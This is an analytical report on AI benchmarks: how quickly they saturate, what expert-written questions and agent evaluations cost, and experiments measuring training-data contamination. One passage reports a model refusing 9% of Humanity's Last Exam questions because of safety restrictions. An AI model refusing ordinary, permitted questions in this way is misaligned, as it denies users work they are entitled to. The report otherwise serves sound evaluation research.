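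FrontierMath saturated much more abruptly. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported that the model set records of 29% on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, and 10% on Tier 4. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that by spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Within months, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the Tier 4 problems.

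Some of the last jump in scores came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, and correct solutions can earn more points once the answer key is right. But the rise was far too large to come only from these corrections, and it exceeded what Epoch had expected given the problems' difficulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. That estimate was reasonable for those models, but it was a poor predictor of how long the problems would stay difficult.

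By contrast, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly until spring 2026 and then almost stopped rising. An online summary of Anthropic's results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% with tools. Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 65.0%. The difference is larger without tools, with Mythos Preview at 56.8% and Fable 5.1 at 60.9%, according to that summary and to Anthropic figures that the software company Vellum reproduced.

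A plateau in scores may partly reflect which questions companies allow their models to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions because of its safety restrictions and still set a record of 53%. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the best model scores 68%. That model answers 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 58% of the knowledge questions, so the remaining difficulty is largely in recalling obscure facts.

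The three times in the table (39, 24 and 22 months) are too few to establish a steady decline, and the benchmarks started at very different levels of difficulty. The best model at MMLU's release already answered nearly half the questions correctly, whereas the leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath when it came out. Fast saturation is also not new, since GLUE lasted only about a year. But models now advance through a wider range of difficulty in a year, so a test has to start with research problems to last about as long as GPQA did with graduate-level questions.

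### Whether short-lived benchmarks are worth making

Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch, discussed the pessimistic case with a colleague on the same podcast. Their interviewer pointed out that FrontierMath seemed to be approaching saturation after one or two years, even though Epoch had worked hard to make it last. New benchmarks could cost millions of dollars, and even with unlimited money, a team might spend six months writing a test that new models could solve by the time it was ready.

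Adamczewski had just had a similar experience with MirrorCode, a benchmark he was building. It requires a model to recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code the model cannot read. He designed the benchmark to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. One was to recreate a text converter whose original had about 16,000 lines of code, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. In his tests, models still could not recreate programs of around 100,000 lines, though he suspected that they might with a larger computing budget.

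The two men replied that costs matter only relative to benefits, which are also growing. Knowing what a powerful system can do is worth more than knowing what a weak one can do, and if every other test were saturated, the only unsaturated one would be extremely valuable. They also suggested that makers try a few sample tasks on current models before building anything large, release a small test early, and abandon the project if models solve that test. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools already doubled his speed.

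Burnham went further and said that a saturated benchmark "is not a problem", even if models solve it completely on the day it comes out. MirrorCode showed whether a model could rebuild a 16,000-line program, which people could only guess before. Burnham's point is right, but it covers only one use of benchmarks. A 96% score on GPQA shows that a model can answer hard science questions of that type. It does not help a buyer choose between two models at 95% and 96%, and it cannot show whether next year's model is better. Developers and investors mostly want to compare models and track improvement, which is why they keep needing new tests.

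Old benchmark results can still help track progress if someone links them to newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method from Epoch for putting many benchmarks on one scale, which relies on testing many of the same models on many of the same benchmarks. For example, a model tested on both MMLU and FrontierMath helps connect a 2021 model tested only on MMLU with a 2026 model tested only on FrontierMath. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses this approach, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The scale can remain useful after any one test saturates, but only while makers keep adding tests that the newest models fail.

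Another way to get more from easy questions is to score them more strictly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, their scores spread out to between 80.5% and 92.4%. Much of this change comes from multiplication, since a model that is right 98% of the time gets four independent questions all right 92% of the time, and a model that is right 96% of the time does so 85% of the time. The stricter score is still closer to what a user who depends on the model would want to know.

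Artificial Analysis took a third approach with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and now scores models on the other 40. The best model gets 72% of these, and would score 84% on the full set if it also solved the 30 easy ones. Removing the easy questions leaves more room for scores to rise without making any problem harder, but it also leaves fewer questions for comparing models.

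Older reasoning benchmarks used text-only questions that were quick for experts and easy to grade, and Epoch's article on these benchmarks recommends that new tests give up at least one of those features. One option is to use problems that no human has solved, as Epoch did in FrontierMath: Open Problems and then, in September 2026, in FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems. Another is to use long tasks, but METR's measure of how long a task models can complete had itself saturated by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

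The pessimists are therefore right that no fixed test is likely to track the frontier for long, but such tests are still useful. Benchmarks now require more regular spending because they have to be replaced as models improve.

### Demand for harder tests and who supplies them

The dates fit the idea that saturation creates demand for new benchmarks. GPQA appeared in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 had come close to the expert estimate on MMLU. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam followed within 14 months. Their makers could see the trend and released them about a year before GPQA saturated.

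Evaluators' lists also show demand for new tests. Artificial Analysis now classes GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark in which models carry out tasks by typing commands, appeared in April 2025 and had reached version 4.0 by September 2026.

Saturation alone doesn't explain why nonprofits and companies began writing the hardest benchmarks, because benchmarks were also saturating when universities wrote the replacements. Academics wrote most of the successors to GLUE, and a university group wrote GPQA when MMLU began to saturate. Nonprofits and a data company produced the two best-known successors only after that.

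Speed might be part of that help. Adamczewski remarked that benchmarks had historically come from academia, where a team works in private for months before releasing a polished paper. If a test is useful for two years, a year of private preparation is a serious disadvantage, because models keep improving in the meantime. An organisation with permanent engineers can release a rough version and revise it. This is one practitioner's impression, though, and university teams can release a benchmark before formal publication, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they put MMLU online in 2020, months before it was published at a conference.

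The October index from Artificial Analysis shows where some replacement benchmarks now come from. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis makes itself, each have 15% of the weight. HLE-Diamond, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 10%. Artificial Analysis is not a neutral judge of who makes the best benchmarks, since it includes its own, but these organisations evidently had the money and staff to produce new tests as the old ones became saturated.

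Some hard tests can be made with little money. At a company retreat, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, labelled them, and asked models at which step of the instructions each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch's article suggests that one person could still make an interesting visual benchmark like this in a week, which is little enough time for any doctoral student. Benchmarks in research mathematics and graduate science need more money because few people can write the questions and their time is expensive.

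## What hard benchmarks cost to write and to run

GPQA, New York University's set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000 to produce in 2023, excluding the lead researcher's salary. Three years earlier, MMLU had taken its questions from free websites. If the price of expert questions pushed benchmark-making out of universities, costs should have kept rising after GPQA until university groups could no longer pay. Known budgets did rise, but most are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running the tests has also become expensive, especially for agent benchmarks.

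### Where GPQA's $120,000 went

Six people worked on each GPQA question:

1. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote it, which took about 30 minutes.
2. A second specialist in the same field spent about 15 minutes answering it and commenting on it. The writer could then revise the question once.
3. A third specialist answered the revised version, again in about 15 minutes.
4. Three people with expertise in other fields tried to answer it with full access to the web, at roughly 20 minutes each.

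These round figures add up to two hours per question. The group paid almost $100 an hour on average, so each question cost about $200.

The specialists' answers show whether a question has one correct answer that other experts can find, and the outsiders' answers show whether an intelligent person with a search engine could find it too. If outsiders earned the same for any answer, they could give up early and make a question look harder than it was, so the group offered them large bonuses for correct answers. The outsiders spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

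The specialists gave the writer's answer only 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may have been faulty or ambiguous. GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, has only 198 of the roughly 560 questions that the group collected. It includes a question only if both specialists answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

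A maker has to pay for the rejected questions as well as the good ones:

cost per surviving item = (writing + review) / acceptance rate

Each question submitted for GPQA Diamond cost about $50 to write and about $150 to review, and about 35% were accepted. That works out to about $570 per accepted question, close to the $606 from dividing the total cost of $120,000 by the 198 questions in the set.

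As a hypothetical example with harder questions, suppose an item costs $500 to write and $300 to review, and the maker rejects half. Each surviving item then costs $1,600, and 300 of them cost $480,000 before staff salaries. If the maker rejects three quarters, the total doubles to $960,000. Makers of frontier benchmarks often discard or rewrite questions that current models can answer, so better models can make a benchmark more expensive to produce even if experts' pay stays the same.

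Writing a GPQA question cost more than twenty times as much as writing one for the earlier *QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Freelance writers for *QuALITY* earned $12.50 per passage, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that was clear but hard to answer in a hurry. This averaged $2.10 a question, including platform fees but not the cost of checking.

*ExpertQA* (2023) hired experts for less, recruiting 484 people through the online platform Prolific at $15 an hour plus bonuses. All had formal education and at least three years' experience in their field. They took about 14 minutes to assess each question and answer, which comes to roughly $3.50. GPQA paid over six times ExpertQA's hourly rate for questions hard enough that capable people would get them wrong even with a search engine. People who can write such questions usually have good jobs already, so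 a benchmark maker also has to find some who are interested in the work for its own sake.

### Prizes, piece rates and professional teams

Humanity's Last Exam replaced hourly pay with a contest. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) offered a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the resulting paper. According to Scale Labs, the company's research site, the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

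The prizes average about $167 for each of the exam's 3,000 questions, less than GPQA's makers paid for easier ones, and at least 2,450 of the questions won nothing. One contributor lists 14 accepted questions and a total prize of $500 on a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. At GPQA's rate of $200 a question, the organisers would have paid $600,000 for the accepted questions, plus more for the rejected ones. They made up part of the difference by offering authorship, which is most valuable to academics, so university researchers did much of the writing for a benchmark that belongs to a nonprofit and a data company.

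Epoch AI paid FrontierMath's writers by the problem. Its 2024 job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $300 for the easiest acceptable problem and up to $1,000 for the hardest, plus $2,000 a month for full-time writers. Applicants needed a doctorate in mathematics or an equivalent background. Writers also had to review each other's problems and keep drafts off services such as Google Drive and Slack, in case the text ended up in a training set.

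Epoch expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month and contribute 30 to 100 problems over a project of four to six months. Five months' pay would be about $50,000, or about $500 to $1,670 a problem.

An outsider who worked from Epoch's job adverts estimated FrontierMath's total cost at $400,000 to $2 million. The low figure is based on 1,000 problems at $300 each and $100,000 for a project leader. The high figure is based on $1,000 a problem, 60 full-time contractors for three months, and 50% for overheads. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* puts the benchmark's core at only 300 problems, which OpenAI commissioned. For that number, the same assumptions give a range of about $190,000 to $1.1 million. The upper end is probably still too high, since Epoch advertised for at most three authors and most of the 60 or so mathematicians who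 contributed are unlikely to have worked full-time. The lower end leaves out overheads and rejected problems. Neither figure includes the cost of later repairs, such as Epoch's corrections to Tier 4 in 2026.

Tests of professional work cost more per task. Mercor, a data company, says it spent more than $500,000 on the 200 tasks in the first version of its AI Productivity Index (APEX) in 2025, or over $2,500 a task. The tasks came from law, medicine, finance and consulting.

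*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate successor. Mercor recruited 256 professionals with an average of 12.9 years' experience. Teams acted out client projects for five to ten days, with one person as the client and others in roles such as partner and associate. They produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real project would generate, an average of 166 files for each of the 33 projects. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files, along with model answers and marking criteria, and tested drafts on leading AI models as they wrote. Experts later did 96 tasks that they had not worked on before and found small faults in about 10% of them.

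Vidgen and colleagues give no budget. If each team had four people working eight hours a day for 7.5 working days at $81 an hour, the average rate Mercor advertised in 2025, the 33 projects would have cost roughly $640,000 before anyone wrote a task.

For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, one major expense was paying people to take the test. Experts made 71 attempts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation results. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) says participants had eight hours to get the best score they could. At $100 an hour, 71 full attempts would cost about $57,000, and renting the graphics processors at the EvalEval price of $2.50 an hour would add between $1,400 and $8,500. Epoch AI got human scores for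 FrontierMath more cheaply through a 4.5-hour contest that offered participants $150 each and a share of $10,000 in prizes, according to its *FrontierMath competition*.

| Benchmark | What the figure covers | Items | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, 2021 | Writers' pay | – | $2.10 |
| GPQA, 2023 | $120,000, without the project leader's salary | About 560 | About $210 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2023 | The same $120,000 | 198 | $606 |
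| FrontierMath, 2024 | Authors' expected pay | 300 | $500 to $1,670 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | $500,000 in prizes | 3,000 | $167 |
| APEX, 2025 | More than $500,000 in development costs | 200 | More than $2,500 |

A group at New York University spent $120,000 on GPQA, and one at Stanford spent roughly $100,000 on running HELM. Either budget would have covered RE-Bench's human attempts. FrontierMath probably cost 1.5 to 9 times as much as GPQA, and the first APEX cost at least four times as much as GPQA. Cost is therefore a plausible obstacle to a university version of FrontierMath or APEX, although New York University could afford to make GPQA, a hard science test. Universities might also be able to raise more than these two groups spent.

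Access to experts may matter as much as the total budget. Mercor reports that it pays its network of experts $4 million a day, so it spends as much as GPQA's entire budget about every 43 minutes. It has already found and vetted these experts and has a system for paying them. A doctoral student who wants 50 lawyers has to start from scratch, and may never need lawyers again after the paper is published.

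### What one evaluation costs

Running a benchmark used to cost less than writing one, but an agent benchmark may need dozens of model calls per task, and each call costs money.

The best public accounts of these costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project based at Princeton University. The team tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. Setting up a single benchmark could also take someone a week, and running tasks one after another could take several weeks. The team wrote software that spread the runs over hundreds of rented virtual machines and cut the running time to hours.

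The cost of running a test depends heavily on the model and on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls its retries. When the group collected its prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. A full run of GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost anywhere from under $8 to $2,829.

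More recent prices are similar. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) lists the cost of running five agent benchmarks as of June 2026, with the same scaffold for each model. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, cost between $715 and $935. All five together cost about $2,700 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $5,700 with Claude 5.

Running a benchmark once is also unreliable, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On APEX-Agents, the best model passed 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts. EvalEval estimates that repeating every Princeton run eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. As of April 2026, the Princeton group had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

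The grid of results still has large gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses data from the leaderboard after it had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models. Only nine of the models had results on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing because of the expense. Stanford's HELM group had filled 96% of a comparable grid in 2022, when most tests needed only short answers.

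Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars to run on one model. In PaperBench, from OpenAI, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. According to the EvalEval analysis, the model fees are about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in total, when the agent uses OpenAI's o1. Another model then marks the work against 8,316 criteria, which adds $1,320. With processor rental, one evaluation costs about $9,500. Marking with o1 instead would cost about $16,600. Running six models three times each would cost about $171,000, even with the cheaper marker.

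*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* concludes that academic groups now run out of money before they run out of technical ability, and notes that one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. HELM is a better comparison, since travel budgets are small and research groups normally pay for experiments from other funds. The Princeton project cost $40,000, less than half as much as HELM, so a university could clearly afford a first round of results. The version with eight repeats would cost about three times as much as HELM, and the evaluator would have to keep paying as new models came out.

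Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, which often score higher when more money is spent on their reasoning. Cottier therefore expected thorough, timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, even as the price of matching the previous year's abilities fell sharply.

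A benchmark's maker does not necessarily pay all these running costs. Developers pay to test their own models, and the maker can publish results for a few models and leave others to test the rest. High running costs are therefore a better explanation for why universities might stop maintaining leaderboards than for why they might stop writing questions.

### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shrink

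An evaluator can save money by running only part of a benchmark. This works very well for static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once. One group could cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%.

Such large cuts are possible because most questions in a big test are redundant. A question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't help distinguish between them, and many of the others separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. Item response theory, a statistical method, uses past results to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it distinguishes between models, so an evaluator can choose a small, informative set. A 2% error is harmless when one model scores 60% and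 another 80%, but it matters much more when the five best models are within two points of each other, as they often are on a saturated test.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and each remaining task still needs a long and expensive run. Results also vary more from run to run. A set of tasks that ranks agents well with one scaffold may rank them badly with another.

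Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested a simple way to choose tasks. If a fraction p of earlier agents solved a task, the information it gives about a new agent's ability is roughly:

information = p × (1 − p)

The product of a task's success and failure rates is highest, at 0.25, when half of the agents succeed. It is 0.21 when 30% or 70% succeed and only about 0.05 when 95% do. Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, shrinking the set by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The EvalEval analysis rounds this range to 2 to 3.5.

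The smaller sets ranked agents well but predicted their scores less reliably. Across several kinds of test, including some with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods ordered at least 90% of agent pairs correctly. The best methods for predicting scores explained 90% of the variation in the easiest test and 54% in the hardest. An evaluator can use a smaller set to choose between two agents, but should not report its score as if it came from the full benchmark.

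The method is also poorly suited to frontier benchmarks. When the best agents fail most tasks, few have success rates between 30% and 70%, the range the method relies on. Ndzomga had to exclude SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from the main results because only four of its 65 tasks were in that range. A new benchmark has no past results, so someone has to pay for full runs before anyone can use the method.

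*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) improved on these savings and chose tasks without using any past results. Its most accurate method for estimating scores sorted tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it mentioned an error, then took tasks from each category in turn. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47. The estimated score was off by only 0.8 of a percentage point, compared with a standard error of about 4 points for a random sample of 100 tasks, though a single example may be partly luck. Across ten benchmarks, each cut to a fifth of its tasks, the method had the lowest median error on five.

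Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of each task instead. In one software repair, an agent made the correct change at step 23 but continued testing until step 45. Their program checks for signs of success or failure, such as repeated edits that keep producing the same error, and stops the run once it can predict the result with high confidence. It saved 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks and changed agents' scores by one or two points on average. Combining the largest of these savings with a fivefold cut in tasks would reduce the total cost by a factor of almost seven. But the program was trained on more than 21,000 earlier runs, which a new benchmark does not have.

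Neither method greatly reduces the cost of running tests such as RE-Bench, in which the agent spends hours training another model. Training is the task, so shortening it would change what the benchmark measures.

### The benchmark ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a theoretical reason to expect writing costs to keep rising. They treat a benchmark as an instrument that wears out and has to be replaced. A model's score has three parts:

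score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / B

B is the benchmark's validity, which here means its power to distinguish between the best models. If B halves, the effect of noise on the score doubles. Each item contributes to B as follows:

contribution = weight × φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Capability is the level of the best current models. φ is largest when an item's difficulty matches that level, because items that are far too easy or too hard do not distinguish between those models. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have been able to learn the item in advance. As models improve, easy items no longer distinguish between the best ones, so the benchmark's maker has to add harder items.

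Esposito and Zhang predict that the cost of replacing benchmark items will accelerate, but this follows only because they assume that an item's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty. If cost were the square of difficulty, for example, moving from difficulty 10 to 11 would add 21 units of cost, while moving from 20 to 21 would add 41. Since useful items have to get harder as the best models improve, the cost of replacing them accelerates as well.

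Esposito and Zhang support the assumption with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour on this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. Micro1 has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgement is scarce and valuable, and the data cover AI training and evaluation work in general, not just benchmark writing.

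Even if taken at face value, the data show only that harder work pays more. They compare just the top and bottom quarters, so they can't show whether the cost accelerates as difficulty rises. A 28-point premium is also far too small to explain the rise in the price of benchmark items. It would raise a wage of $100 an hour to about $128, while the cost per item rose from about $210 for GPQA to more than $2,500 for APEX.

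Most of that increase probably came from longer tasks. GPQA needed about two hours of paid work per question. At Mercor's average rate of $81 an hour, $2,500 would buy about 31 hours, and even at the $200 rate for its most senior experts, it would buy more than 12. Some of APEX's budget may have gone to other things, but higher wages alone cannot explain the difference. Replacement costs may therefore rise steeply, as Esposito and Zhang argue, but mainly for a different reason than the one they give.

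Their argument about underinvestment is more convincing. Anyone can use a public benchmark, so its maker receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose an improvement to a test would be worth a total of $1 million to the people who rely on its scores, but the maker would capture only 10% of that. The maker would spend at most $100,000, so it would not make the improvement if it cost $300,000, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost. In the model, the maker's share is α, and private makers spend too little whenever α is below 1.

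The size of α presumably differs between organisations, which could help explain who makes benchmarks now. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said that evaluation and training use the same type of data, so a benchmark can advertise what Mercor sells. A developer can use a good test to improve its own models. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems and puts proceeds towards expanding the benchmark, whose main cost is paying mathematicians. University groups can seldom earn money in these ways. They do gain citations and jobs for their students, which were enough to motivate much of the work on earlier benchmarks, but the model doesn't include these rewards.

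### Hard tests that borrow their answers

In the model, benchmark makers also have to pay elite experts to make a test hard, but several recent tests are exceptions. The clearest is Epoch AI's IKEA test. Greg Burnham thinks one person can still build this kind of visual benchmark in a week. He was more cautious about other kinds of test, and wrote for Epoch AI that moving beyond the old format generally takes more time and money.

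Benchmark makers can also reuse work that other people have already paid for, as MMLU did with exam questions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work, using a process the organisers had developed over decades. Burnham suggests using the judging at scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story competitions in the same way. Tom Adamczewski's MirrorCode reuses existing software. The original program's output serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one, and a maker can raise the difficulty by choosing a larger program.

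These tests still need skilled labour. Adamczewski told Epoch AI that MirrorCode had only one main engineer and that three would have made the work much faster. Burnham personally reviews every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and finds that the hardest part is thinking of a suitable one, which AI systems are not yet good at. A university department can supply one engineer or one mathematician with a good idea, but would find it much harder to assemble 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers.

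## Experiments on contamination and the case for secret test sets

In 2024 Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check school arithmetic problems, about 50% more than GPQA had cost. The company wanted problems that could not be in any model's training data, so it could measure how much contamination had inflated scores on an older, public test. The worst-affected model scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the best models scored almost the same on both. But these were easy questions, and contamination can inflate scores far more on hard ones.

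### How memorised answers raise a score

Suppose a model can solve a fraction a of a benchmark's items unaided and has memorised the answers to a fraction m, with easy and hard items equally likely to be among them. Memory helps only with the items that the model could not have solved anyway, so:

score = a + m × (1 − a)

A model that can solve 90% of a benchmark's items scores 92% if it has memorized the answers to a random 20% of them, a gain of 2 points. With the same share memorized, a model that can solve only 10% of the items scores 28%, nearly three times its true ability. A leak therefore inflates scores most on frontier benchmarks, which the best models mostly fail.

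Researchers test for contamination in three main ways:

1. They write a new version of the benchmark and compare scores on the old and new items.
2. They compare scores on items published before and after the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends.
3. They look for signs of memorisation in how much probability the model gives to the exact wording of the items, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3 and MMLU.

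### Scale AI's rewritten arithmetic test

The older test was GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a matching set called GSM1k. Without using a language model, annotators looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps, producing 2,108 in all. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. After an audit and a final cut to match the size of GSM8k's answers, 1,205 problems remained, at about $150 each.

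The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may have been slightly easier. The team also tested models older than GSM8k, but this was a weak check because GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

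The table gives results for eight of the models, with scores as percentages and drops in percentage points. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with a different prompt.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
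| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models mostly did about as well on both sets. For a model that scores around 75%, a drop has to reach roughly 3.5 points to be statistically significant, so the largest drops are real but many of the smaller ones could be chance. The drops also depended on the prompt. With the other prompt, Llama 3 8B's shrank by almost two thirds and Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from almost nothing to 3.5 points, although the next version of Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no such drop.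 The pattern across families is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

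The formula for memorised answers supports this reading. GPT-4o failed only about 7% of the new problems, so memory could not have added much to its score. Given the margin of error, it could have memorised between none and about 30% of GSM8k's answers. The experiment is good evidence that contamination barely affected the leading models' arithmetic scores in 2024, but it provides little evidence of whether those models had seen the test, or of how much contamination would affect scores on a test that they mostly failed.

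### Searching for memorised text

Where possible, Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to GSM8k's wording. They added up the log probabilities of successive pieces of text and divided by the number of characters to compare models that split text differently. Models that gave the wording higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

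The exceptions show that this method is an unreliable detector. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the wording a fairly low probability, so someone relying on this test alone would have cleared it. The same person would have suspected the Llemma models, which gave the wording a high probability. But those models had almost no drop, and their makers had found only a few GSM8k problems in the training data, which is public.

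Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions probably don't fully explain the drops. A developer can also train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, or build several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score. Hiding the test items makes both harder, but a developer who knows a test's style and subject can still prepare for it.

### Old and new programming problems

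*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on old and new problems instead of writing a matching test. The team, from Berkeley, MIT and Cornell, collected 511 problems that three programming-contest websites had published between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded each problem's date. GPT-4o did considerably worse on problems that the site LeetCode published starting in November 2023, the model's stated cutoff. DeepSeek's scores fell on problems published starting in September 2023, the month it was released, and the scores of Mistral's Codestral fell on problems published after January 2024.

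GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores each dropped around the model's own cutoff or release. If contest problems had simply become harder, the models' scores should have dropped at about the same time. The exact timing is uncertain because each monthly sample had only about 18 LeetCode problems. Still, GPT-4o lost a lot on the contest problems and almost nothing on GSM1k. The formula predicts this for a model that has seen some of both tests, since memory could raise its score far more on contest programming than on school arithmetic.

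Programming contests provide similar evidence. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that tested models on problems from the contest site Codeforces. On problems published before their training cutoff, models did better the more often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their scores were sharply lower on problems published after the cutoff.

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text, but Jain and colleagues point out that a rephrased question can get past such a search. Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, so they depend on questions that have known release dates or are kept secret.

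### Five ways to protect a test

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's maker puts in every file so that developers can find and discard those files before training. It costs nothing and needs no staff after release. But it works only if developers filter for it and everyone who reposts the questions includes the code.

Scale AI at first kept GSM1k private, except for the examples in the paper. It promised to release the rest when three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that other benchmark makers make similar promises, since these give outsiders a date when they can check the questions. Until then, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions, and Scale AI sold training data to the developers whose models it was testing.

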